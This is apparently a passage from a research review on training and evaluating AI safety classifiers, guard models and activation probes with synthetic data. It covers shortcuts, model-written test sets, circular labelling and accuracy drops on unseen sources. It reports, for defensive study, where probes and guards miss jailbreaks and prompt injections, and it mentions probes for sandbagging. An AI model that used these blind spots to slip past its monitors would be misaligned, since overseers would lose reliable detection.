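| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.5 | +7.8 | +8.2 | +7.2 |

The first four detectors, which had already been trained on hate speech datasets, gained an average of 8.3 points on HateBenchSet, the model-written benchmark, and less than half a point on the human-written ones. This suggests that they partly learned how models write, but doesn't prove it. HateBenchSet covers the same 34 identity groups as the new training data, so the detectors may have learned more about those groups instead. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, gained about equally on all the benchmarks, so it clearly learned something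 from the synthetic data about hate speech as people write it.

Training on synthetic data alone can also produce a competitive detector. Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, a small model, for the task using only PersonaHate. Its F1 averaged 77.5% over the four benchmarks, compared with 78.5% for Cardiff-RoBERTa, which its developers had trained on 13 hate speech datasets. However, the four benchmarks include the model-written one, where DeBERTa-v3 did best.

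The number of generators mattered too. With 10,000 training examples and five identity groups in both cases, using eight generators instead of one raised average F1 by 3.9 points. The gain on the Davidson tweets was about 8 points. Eight generators are less likely to share one stock phrase, so a shortcut specific to any of them becomes less useful. They also express hatred in more ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the contributions of these two effects.

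Pletenev and colleagues trained systems to rewrite toxic text politely rather than detect it, keeping the source sentences fixed and varying who wrote the toxic versions. On a combined measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency, the system trained on human toxic text scored 0.481, and those trained on model-written versions scored between 0.428 and 0.459. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the narrower range of insults in the model-written text, but their figures support this only loosely. The system trained on text from the generator with the fewest distinct insults (293) left 37 different insults in its output, while one trained on text from a generator with 342 left 45.

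In some settings, training on synthetic data did no measurable harm. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) reports that in Hindi and Vietnamese, classifiers trained on synthetic examples matched or beat classifiers trained only on real ones. Real examples were scarce, so the classifiers trained only on them were a weak baseline.

A classifier can learn a generator's habits without losing accuracy. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of classifiers for film reviews, news topics and spam, some on real text only and others on text partly or wholly written by a model. They chose generation prompts that kept the two groups about equally accurate on real text. They then gave each classifier 200 synthetic texts and used only its confidence in the correct labels to infer which group it belonged to. Classifiers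 trained on synthetic text were more confident, and the method identified the right group about 87% of the time.

So learning from artifacts doesn't always reduce accuracy on real text. It could still cause trouble for a safety team, because scores that run high on synthetic text are a poor guide for setting the threshold on real text.

### Probes

A model's activations also encode style, length and format, so a probe trained on them can learn artifacts too. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, then tested them on outside datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model in the comparison caught 55%. The probes had learned something that transfers, but without matching probes trained on natural conversations, the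 figures don't show whether, or by how much, synthetic training reduced performance.

In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on thousands of negative examples and only a few real positives, plus varying numbers of positives written by a language model. The synthetic positives could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. One possible reason is that when most positives are model-written and the negatives aren't, a probe can easily separate the two by detecting which text is model-written.

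### Testing for shortcuts

The simplest test is to train a second classifier on surface features alone, such as length, punctuation, spelling errors and the first few words. If it predicts the labels well, the dataset contains cues that have little to do with meaning. To decide what counts as "well", the developer shuffles the labels at random, retrains the surface classifier, and repeats this many times. Shuffling breaks any real connection between features and labels, so these scores show what chance alone can produce. On 1,000 balanced test examples from the toy pool, accuracy with shuffled labels would mostly fall between 47% and 53%, while the stock opening alone would give 90% with the real labels.

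*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) includes this test in a pipeline that generates court communications to train a model that routes such messages to the right office. The developers also plant artificial cues to check whether the test finds them. If it misses a planted cue, then finding no other cues is only weak evidence that the data has none.

Some surface features are legitimately related to the label. A message that doesn't involve the institution as a party really is more likely to be none of its business, so Antunes and colleagues allow that feature to predict that label. They then check that other metadata can't separate the labels among messages that share the feature. A safety team would have to make similar exceptions, since jailbreaks may really be longer than ordinary requests. Shuffling can't determine which exceptions are justified, because it shows only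 that a connection isn't due to chance.

The surface test can also miss features that nobody thought to include. When many examples are rewordings of the same original, researchers have to shuffle those examples' labels as a group, or the range of chance scores will be too narrow. Even when the data contain a cue, the trained classifier may not use it.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) addresses that last gap with counterfactual edits, which change one feature of a text without changing its meaning. A language model first reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The pipeline keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For examples where a pattern points to the wrong label, it then checks whether the classifier makes the corresponding mistake more often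 than when the pattern is absent.

For the patterns that remain, GPT-4o edits each text to remove the pattern, the code confirms that it is gone, and a second model checks that the meaning has survived. With x for the original text, x′ for the edited one and y for the label that the pattern suggests, the effect is

Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

A clearly negative average means the classifier relied on the pattern. In the toy case, removing the stock opening from a message without an explicit request lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.03, so Δp is about −0.67.

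The edits show that the same data can produce different shortcuts in different classifiers. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data, the pipeline found associations but no pattern that the classifier relied on. Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to rebalance training for a toxicity classifier on public comments, and its accuracy on the worst-served group matched that of a method that needs hand-labelled demographic data. People wrote the text in all these datasets, so shortcuts are a problem for text classification in general, not just for synthetic data.

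Counterfactual edits have limits that matter especially for synthetic data. A line of code can detect a stock phrase, but an evenly polished style is harder to express as true or false, and a small edit won't remove it. UNMASK also has an optional filter that discards patterns found in too large a share of a class, on the assumption that they define the class. Depending on the setting, that filter could discard an opening that appears in 90% of the harmful examples. GPT-4o also writes part of the edited text, so a classifier may react to GPT-4o's style instead of the missing pattern. A similar GPT-4o edit that leaves the pattern in place would give a baseline for that effect.

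Researchers can test whether a probe relies on particular text by deleting that text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. When the researchers removed text that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.38. They also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On those models, the sandbagging probe's AUC was 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.89 on the unfiltered text. These drops show that the probes depend on text that reveals the behaviour. Whether that is a shortcut depends on whether such text will also be present when the probe is used.

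## Are model-written test sets easier than human-written ones?

A model-written test can overstate a classifier's accuracy if its examples are easier to classify than users' messages, even when the classifier was trained entirely on real messages. The closest comparisons come from reading comprehension, where researchers can match a model-written test with a human-written one of the same design.

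### Two reading tests, rewritten by a model

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasovic (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two carefully human-written tests. CondaQA tests reasoning about negation. For example, a passage containing "No ferries ran during the strike" might be paired with the question "Could a commuter have crossed by boat that week?" Each question comes with three edited versions of its passage: one reworded, one in which the negation applies to something else, and one without the negation. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as the difference between two prices in a passage.

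Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students compared human-written and generated items in random order. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid under the original guidelines, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP questions, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. But human writers did better on some of the edits.

To compare difficulty, the researchers kept only generated items that one of them considered valid and that at least two of three crowd workers answered the same way. They then gave both versions to five models. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and a word-overlap score for DROP, both in percent.

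| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Scores averaged 6.8 points higher on generated text than on human text for CondaQA, and 20.8 points higher for DROP. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions, gained less on CondaQA than three of the other four models, so the gains don't come from models doing better on text they wrote themselves. Llama-3.3-70B was the clearest exception, getting a CondaQA question right for all four passages 51.2% of the time with human text and 36.4% with generated text.

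The DROP gap is probably too large, because the human-written sample was unusually hard. It contained only questions for which people had also written a more complex variant. On 1,000 questions from the ordinary DROP test, GPT-4o scored 83.1%, almost the same as its 84.8% on the generated version. CondaQA doesn't have this problem, so its smaller gap is the better estimate.

On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order on the human-written and generated versions. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. But the generated CondaQA set has only 59 questions, so each accuracy score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and some of the reordering could be due to chance.

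The valid generated questions may have been easier partly because they were shorter, averaging 18 words against 27 for the human-written CondaQA questions. The human writers had also interpreted the guidelines loosely and added flourishes of their own, while the generator followed the instructions. The researchers suspect that their prompts, which split the writing into small steps and checked each one, may have made the questions more valid but less difficult.

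### Does the result carry over to moderation?

Model-written safety test sets are probably easier than human-written ones. Safety pipelines start from written guidelines and often discard items on which labellers disagree, as ExpGuard's does, and both steps favour clear-cut cases.

But difficulty has different causes in the two tasks. A reading question is hard when it takes several steps of reasoning, while a message is hard to moderate when its purpose is disguised, it depends on context or it falls near the policy's boundary. A developer can ask a generator for disguised requests and hard negatives. The five models were also general-purpose and had not trained on the test's format, unlike a guard model fine-tuned on similar examples.

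Results from hate speech detection tentatively suggest that model-written test sets are easier. Zhang and colleagues tested four existing detectors without further training. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 85.3% on the model-written HateBenchSet and 79.9%, 75.8% and 55.5% on three human-written sets. But two of the other detectors did better on one of those sets, the Davidson tweets, than on HateBenchSet. The four sets also differ in their share of hateful text and their labelling rules, so we can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from who wrote the text.

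Difficulty also depends on which model wrote the test. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced HateBenchSet, a set of 7,838 hand-labelled texts from six models. Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, flagged 18.5% of the harmless texts by GPT-3.5 and 53.7% of those by GPT-4. Swearing appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53% of GPT-4's, which probably explains much of the difference. A developer who had tested Perspective only on GPT-3.5's texts would have expected about a third of its actual false-alarm rate on GPT-4's.

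### Predicting scores and predicting rankings

An earlier experiment, *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024), measured separately how well synthetic tests predict scores and rankings. It used six datasets covering three tasks: recognising what a user wants (intent detection), rating how similar two sentences are, and finding names of people, places and the like in text. Six models each generated a version of every dataset from a few real examples, then did the tasks on the synthetic versions and on 200 real examples per dataset.

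For the scores, the researchers used the mean squared performance difference,

MSPD = average over the models of (score on real data − score on synthetic data)²

For the rankings, they used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

On SNIPS, a dataset with seven intents, synthetic data predicted both the scores and their order well. The MSPD was at most 0.01, and the rank correlations for F1 ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. On ATIS, which has 17 intents, all about air travel, the version written by GPT-4o had a rank correlation of 0.94 but an MSPD of 0.11. The synthetic scores were therefore typically off by about 33 points (the square root of 0.11 is 0.33), even though their order was nearly perfect.

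The results for finding names showed the reverse. Scores on real and synthetic text were fairly close, but the rank correlation for partly correct answers fell as low as 0.09 on political text. These correlations are rough because they are based on only six models. A random order would reach 0.77 or more about one time in twenty.

Deciding whether a message is harmful resembles intent detection because both tasks assign one label to each message. If the two tasks are similar enough, a synthetic test would be more useful for choosing between safety classifiers than for predicting their accuracy. However, people disagree more often about whether a message is harmful than about whether someone wants to book a flight, so the comparison is imperfect.

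Later results are also mixed. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) tested systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and found a consistent gap between human and synthetic benchmarks, which suggests that the synthetic ones understate the difficulty. However, *SHELF* (2026), a generated benchmark for library-catalogue tasks, cites work by Majurski and Matuszek showing that generated tests based on real documents can reproduce the rankings from human-made ones.

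### Do models do better on their own tests?

Maheshwari and colleagues also asked whether a model has an advantage on a test it wrote. Raw scores can't answer this, because some generators write easier tests for everyone. The bias factor corrects for that. Let m(K, D) be model K's score on test D, and let M(D) be the average score of all the models on D. With D_K for the test that K wrote,

bias factor of K = [m(K, D_K) − M(D_K)] − average over other generators J of [m(K, D_J) − M(D_J)]

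Suppose a model scores 0.90 on a test it wrote, where the average is 0.80, and scores 0.04 above average on tests written by other models. Its bias factor is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. A positive value means the model gains from having written the test.

The paper concludes that smaller models favour their own text and larger ones don't, but its numbers support this only weakly. Mixtral-8x7B had an average bias factor of 0.061, compared with 0.016 for the larger Mixtral model, but more than half of the smaller model's total came from a single dataset of tweets. Among OpenAI's models the order was reversed, with 0.033 for GPT-4o and 0.019 for GPT-4o-mini. Neither Llama model favoured its own text. The paper gives Llama-3-70B's average as −0.095, but that is the sum of its six values. Their mean is about −0.016, which is closer to zero than the smaller Llama's −0.038.

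Newer evidence indicates that large models also have an advantage on tests they write themselves. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote translation tests. Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote the test and graded the translations. On average, the models ranked themselves 0.26 to 0.55 places higher, out of three places, than the other two models ranked them. When the translations were graded with an independent metric, the advantage shrank to between 0.09 and 0.24 places. The effect may be smaller for English, because most of the source texts were in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models wrote repetitively.

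### Grading students and grading models

A test also needs labels, and developers often get them from a language model. They may check the model's labels against human ones on a sample of synthetic text. *RealMath-Eval*, by Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), suggests that such a check can overstate the model's accuracy.

The researchers collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems. They also had a range of mostly small models play the role of a student and write 224 answers to the same problems. Human experts graded both sets by the same process, and the spread of grades was similar. Four models then graded the answers using the reference solution and marking scheme.

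| Grading model | Exact agreement, model-written | Exact agreement, students | Off by 2+ points, model-written | Off by 2+ points, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four graders did worse on the students' answers. Ambiguous marking rules don't explain this, since a second human grader gave the same score as the first on 82% of a sample of 50 student answers and never differed by two points or more.

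Untidy writing doesn't explain much of the difference either. Mao and colleagues took 72 student answers that Gemini had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the logic. Gemini still misgraded 89% of them by that margin. The mistakes in model-written answers fell into tighter clusters of similar errors than those in student answers, and the steps were easier for a language model to predict. If users' harmful requests are also more varied than generated ones, changing the writing style of a synthetic test won't make it representative.

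The experiment covers only 14 problems, and stronger generators might make more varied mistakes. Grading mathematics also requires finer judgment than labelling a message harmful or harmless. Still, anyone who tested Gemini only on model-written answers would have expected fewer than half as many serious errors as it made on students' work.

### Circular labelling

The risk is greatest when models from the same family both write and label the messages, and the developer then trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. If those models mislabel a certain kind of message, the mistake appears in both the training labels and the test labels. The classifier learns the mistake, and the test counts it as correct.

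Suppose a test has 1,000 messages, of which 500 are harmless, 400 are openly harmful and 100 are harmful but veiled, such as a request to track a partner's phone secretly "in case she gets lost". The model family mislabels all 100 veiled messages as harmless and labels the rest correctly. Classifier A, trained on the family's labels, correctly classifies 95% of the harmless and openly harmful messages but flags only 10 of the veiled ones. Classifier B, trained on human labels, correctly classifies 94% of the harmless and openly harmful messages and flags 70 of the veiled ones.

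| | Accuracy, family's labels | Accuracy, correct labels | Recall, family's labels | Recall, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 94.5% | 86.5% | 95% | 78% |
| Classifier B | 87.6% | 91.6% | 94% | 89.2% |

A is 5 points less accurate than B and misses about twice as many harmful messages, yet its measured accuracy is almost 7 points higher under the family's labels. Each veiled request that B catches counts as an error under those labels.

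With two possible labels, the error in the reported accuracy depends on e, the share of test labels that are wrong, and s, the share of those wrong labels that the classifier repeats:

reported accuracy − true accuracy = e × (2s − 1)

For A, this is 0.1 × (1.8 − 1), or 8 points too high. For B, it is 0.1 × (0.6 − 1), or 4 points too low. Wrong labels therefore inflate a classifier's score only when it shares more than half of the mistakes, which is likely if it learned from the same source.

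In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of shared mistakes, using seven models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They divided each model's score by a reference group's average score to allow for differences in difficulty. Models' relative scores were higher on tests they had written and labelled themselves than on human-made tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in general knowledge.

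The researchers then compared three causes and found that wrong labels had by far the largest effect. When they kept the human-written questions and replaced only the answer key with the model's own answers, the model's relative score rose by 0.092 and 0.055. Rewording human questions in the model's style added just 0.021 and 0.006. The model's choice of topics added 0.025 and 0.008, although that estimate used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators.

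These models were answering questions they had labelled, so they could easily repeat their own mistakes. A classifier trained on another model's labels may reproduce that model's mistakes less closely. Human labels on the test set avoid this problem even if a model wrote the text, so the human-labelled WildGuard test is more trustworthy in this respect than a test labelled by the model that generated it.

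### When the synthetic test is the harder one

Generated tests can also be harder than human-written ones. Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, built such a test in *NodeSyn*. Their pipeline divides a topic into three levels of subtopics, searches the web for documents about each, extracts the groups of people affected, and has a model write queries from the results. The researchers sent the queries to four chatbots and had a language model rate the replies.

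On average, the chatbots gave unsafe replies to 16.5% of the NodeSyn queries about self-harm, 7.9% of the human-written ones and 5.1% of those from a generic prompt. For medical advice, the figures were 29.8%, 23.6% and 6.5%. So the synthetic queries from NodeSyn were harder for the chatbots than the human-written ones, while those from the generic prompt were easier.

Asking a model for hard test items may not produce them. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was told to write 385 hard programming problems and later rated 384 of them "medium". A generator's own difficulty labels are therefore weak evidence that a test is hard.

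Rashid and colleagues then ran three guard models on the self-harm queries and replies. The guards flagged 0.56%, 4.21% and 1.44% of the NodeSyn exchanges as violations, while the rater flagged 16.5%. Rashid and colleagues treat this gap as a critical deficiency in the guards, but that conclusion holds only if the rater is right where the guards disagree with it.

Human reviewers checked 700 of the rater's verdicts, drawn from all the datasets, and found 60 errors (8.6%). If the error rate was the same for the NodeSyn self-harm replies and every error was a false alarm, the true share of unsafe replies would be about 7.9%. That is still higher than the share any guard flagged, so rater error at this rate can't easily explain the whole gap.

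A difference in rules could explain this. The rater was told to count a reply as "risky" if, for example, it discussed recovery without offering help resources, and the 16.5% includes risky replies. Two of the guards ran with their default policies, and the third was given a rule against content such as instructions for suicide. None was asked to check for a helpline number. A guard that passes a harmless reply without help resources is therefore following its policy, even though the rater counts the reply as unsafe.

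The results for queries alone are also hard to interpret. One guard passed 56% of the NodeSyn self-harm queries as safe, compared with 14% of the human-written ones. Reviewers had checked whether the queries were on topic, but a guard shouldn't necessarily block every on-topic query. The generic prompt was an explicit request for queries to test a safety filter, whereas NodeSyn's was a request for prompts reflecting the concerns of particular groups, including healthcare professionals. A nurse's question about a patient's earlier self-harm is on topic, and a guard may be right to pass it.

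*Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) has a similar problem. Three Llama Guard models caught only 48% to 51% of the "unsafe" prompts in a generated test for education. All three missed, for example, a request for the answers to science questions before an exam. A school may well want to block that request, but it isn't obviously the kind of dangerous content that the models were trained to recognise.

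The NodeSyn researchers acknowledge that they relied on one rater and recommend adding a second from another model family. They used the guards partly to check for bias in the rater, yet when the guards and the rater disagreed, they attributed the disagreement to the guards. All three guards flagged about 2 to 8 times as many replies to NodeSyn queries as to human-written ones. This finding doesn't depend on the rater, and it supports the claim that NodeSyn queries draw worse replies from chatbots. To find out how many violations the guards missed, people would need to label a sample of the exchanges under each guard's own policy.

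## How much does accuracy fall on data from an unseen source?

A classifier that has learned patterns specific to its training sources should do worse on a source it wasn't trained on. A held-out-source test measures this drop by training the classifier on some sources and testing it on another. In published tests of this kind, the drop ranges from about one point to more than ninety, depending on the training data and what the new source contains.

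### Leaving out one source at a time

In ordinary cross-validation with five folds, the developer shuffles all the examples, splits them into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been the test set. Shuffling puts examples from every source in each part, so the classifier is always tested on sources it has trained on.

The held-out-source version keeps the sources apart. Given datasets D₁ to D_K, the developer

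1. sets aside one dataset, D_i
2. trains a new classifier on all the others
3. scores that classifier on D_i alone
4. repeats this for every i.

The developer has to decide what counts as one source. If the same generator wrote two datasets, leaving out only one keeps the generator's stock phrases in the training data, which makes the test too easy. With synthetic data, leaving out everything from one generator is therefore safer. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) merged two datasets of password-stealing attempts before testing because both used the same system prompt.

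A test on unseen data also needs harmless examples from a new source. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out one family of attacks at a time and reports an average recall of 99.98% on the missing family, with no false positives. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from a single pool. A classifier could get these scores by learning to recognize that pool and flagging everything else. It would then also flag harmless prompts from other sources.

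A source also stops being unseen once developers use it to make choices. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a safety classifier for Polish and tested it on 520 prompts kept out of training. They acknowledge that they selected their best model on these prompts, so its score is probably too high. They had also generated training examples to match the prompts' style. The test was still useful, because two standard changes to training each raised F1 on familiar data and lowered it on the unseen prompts. A team that tested only on familiar data would have adopted both changes.

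### Eighteen datasets and four language models

Fomin's study is the most thorough held-out-source test of this kind. It combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 messages, 47% of them harmful. The harmful messages include plain requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in material an AI system reads, such as an email). The classifiers were probes trained on activations from the end of the user's message.

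| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out source | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The gaps are as Fomin gives them. The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.)

The Llama probe scored the harmless message above the harmful one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in cross-validation, and in 88 of every 1,000 when the source was new. This drop didn't show up on ordinary test data either. The probe's AUC was 0.997 on the official test splits, which six of the datasets have.

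The AUC gap may overstate how much worse the ranking became. Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless messages, so AUC can't be calculated on them separately, and Fomin calculated one AUC from the pooled predictions of all the rounds. Each round has a different classifier. If one classifier's scores are lower overall than another's, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks its own messages well. Accuracy on single datasets avoids this but depends on the threshold. The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on the six datasets with official splits.

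| Dataset | Contents | Same source in training | Source held out | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Company emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Instruction overrides and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
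| safeguard | Manipulative and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The small drop on deepset could be due to chance, because the two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset and deepset's official split has only 116 messages. The other drops are too large to be due to chance.

The average drop doesn't predict the result on a particular new source. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the Llama probe detected 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool output, recall was 98.9% with Llama and 0% with the smallest Qwen model.

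Results also depend on which related sources remain in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. Accuracy was above 98% on data from the training datasets, but on the same Llama model, recall on AdvBench was only 15.2% or 41.7%, depending on the harmful dataset used for training. In the worst case, a probe on Gemma-3-27B detected none of the HarmBench requests. The two studies used different types of probe, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on many sources reduces the problem considerably but doesn't remove it.

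Sometimes the classifier still ranks messages fairly well and only the threshold is wrong. In Fomin's study, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. Keeping the default of 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, but by less than one point on jayavibhav, where accuracy had dropped the most. An operator with some labelled messages from the new source could therefore recover the loss on BIPIA by changing the threshold, but no threshold would help much on jayavibhav. Górski and colleagues also attribute most of their classifier's loss on unseen prompts to scores that were too low, since its ranking stayed good. They warn that refitting the thresholds requires harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Their unseen set contained almost no harmless examples, and thresholds fitted to it flagged every safe message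 as crime.

These results don't isolate the effect of machine-written text, because Fomin's sources mix human and model writing. Some of the large drops involve text that people wrote, such as the Enron emails and the mosscap password attempts, which came from players of an online game. A classifier can therefore lose 17 to 20 points on an unseen source written entirely by people. To find out whether synthetic training data makes the loss larger, researchers would have to vary whether people or models wrote the text while keeping the task fixed, as Kazemi and colleagues did for cyberbullying.

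### Do the probes recognise the datasets?

One possible cause of the drop is that the probes learn to tell the datasets apart and use that to predict the label. To test whether the activations contain enough information for this, Fomin trained another classifier on them to predict which dataset each message came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always choosing the largest dataset.

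In cross-validation, a classifier could score well just by recognising which dataset each message came from. Based on the datasets' sizes and class shares, one that identified every message's dataset and gave that dataset's more common label would be about 90% accurate without learning to detect harm. This would not work on a held-out source, because the training data would include none of its labels. But single-class datasets can't explain the whole gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mix of harmful and harmless messages.

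To look for specific shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given message. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept. A probe trained on the features gives each one a weight, and a feature's retention measures how well its weight survives the removal of a dataset:

r_j = min over i of ( w_j without D_i / w_j with all datasets )

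Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe trains on all the datasets, 1.9 without the Enron emails and 0.06 without jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03, so nearly all of its weight depends on jayavibhav. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features on each model, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). The Llama figure is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

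However, low retention doesn't prove an artifact. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts in the collection and accounts for 6 of the 14 shortcuts on Llama. A feature that responds to requests for a secret password would lose its weight if mosscap were missing, even though the probe should detect such requests.

When Fomin then removed all 14 features, the average AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The result doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because the probe's 131,072 features may include many others that indicate the source.

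Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. The table shows how each changed accuracy on held-out sources.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Setting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero | +0.7 |
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 |
| Giving small datasets moderately more weight | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
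| Giving each dataset equal weight | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

None of these methods comes close to closing the gap. Balancing the classes tested almost nothing new, because the original probe already included it. Fomin describes the tuning of the other methods as reasonable but not exhaustive.

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Fomin concludes that the information that identifies a dataset partly overlaps with the information that identifies harm, so deleting one damages the other. Some overlap is unavoidable in this collection because most of the datasets contain only one class, so knowing whether a message is harmful narrows down which dataset it came from.

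Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that probes rely on phrasing. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests, depending on the model and the datasets. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless requests in a different style without changing their meaning. For probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless dataset, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

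Each probe was trained on only one harmful and one harmless dataset, which made it likely to learn differences in phrasing. Alpaca's instructions were written by a language model, so GPT-4o's rewording may also have contributed to the recovery by making the requests look more like the harmless training data. In that case, the probes would still be relying on a shortcut, but one based on the writer's style instead of the form of the request.

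### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Developers of guard models train on large mixtures of data, which they often don't publish in full, so an outsider can't leave out one source and retrain. Another way to test them is with newly written prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The table gives accuracy for the nine models in the comparison, and its last column covers the harmless prompts from both groups.

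| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 89.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 95.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
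| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

About 62% of the public prompts and 93% of the new ones are harmful, but this difference doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy. Only 10 of the new prompts are harmless, so however the model classified those, it caught between 29% and 36% of the new harmful prompts, compared with about 90% of the harmful public ones. Young puts the margin of error for the 145 new prompts at about 8 points, far less than the drop.

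The share of harmful prompts in each test set matters for Young's advice to judge guard models mainly by how small their drop in accuracy is. A guard that flagged every message would score 62% on the public prompts and 93% on the new ones, so it would appear to improve. The two models with the smallest drops, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, also did worst on harmless prompts, getting about a third of them wrong.

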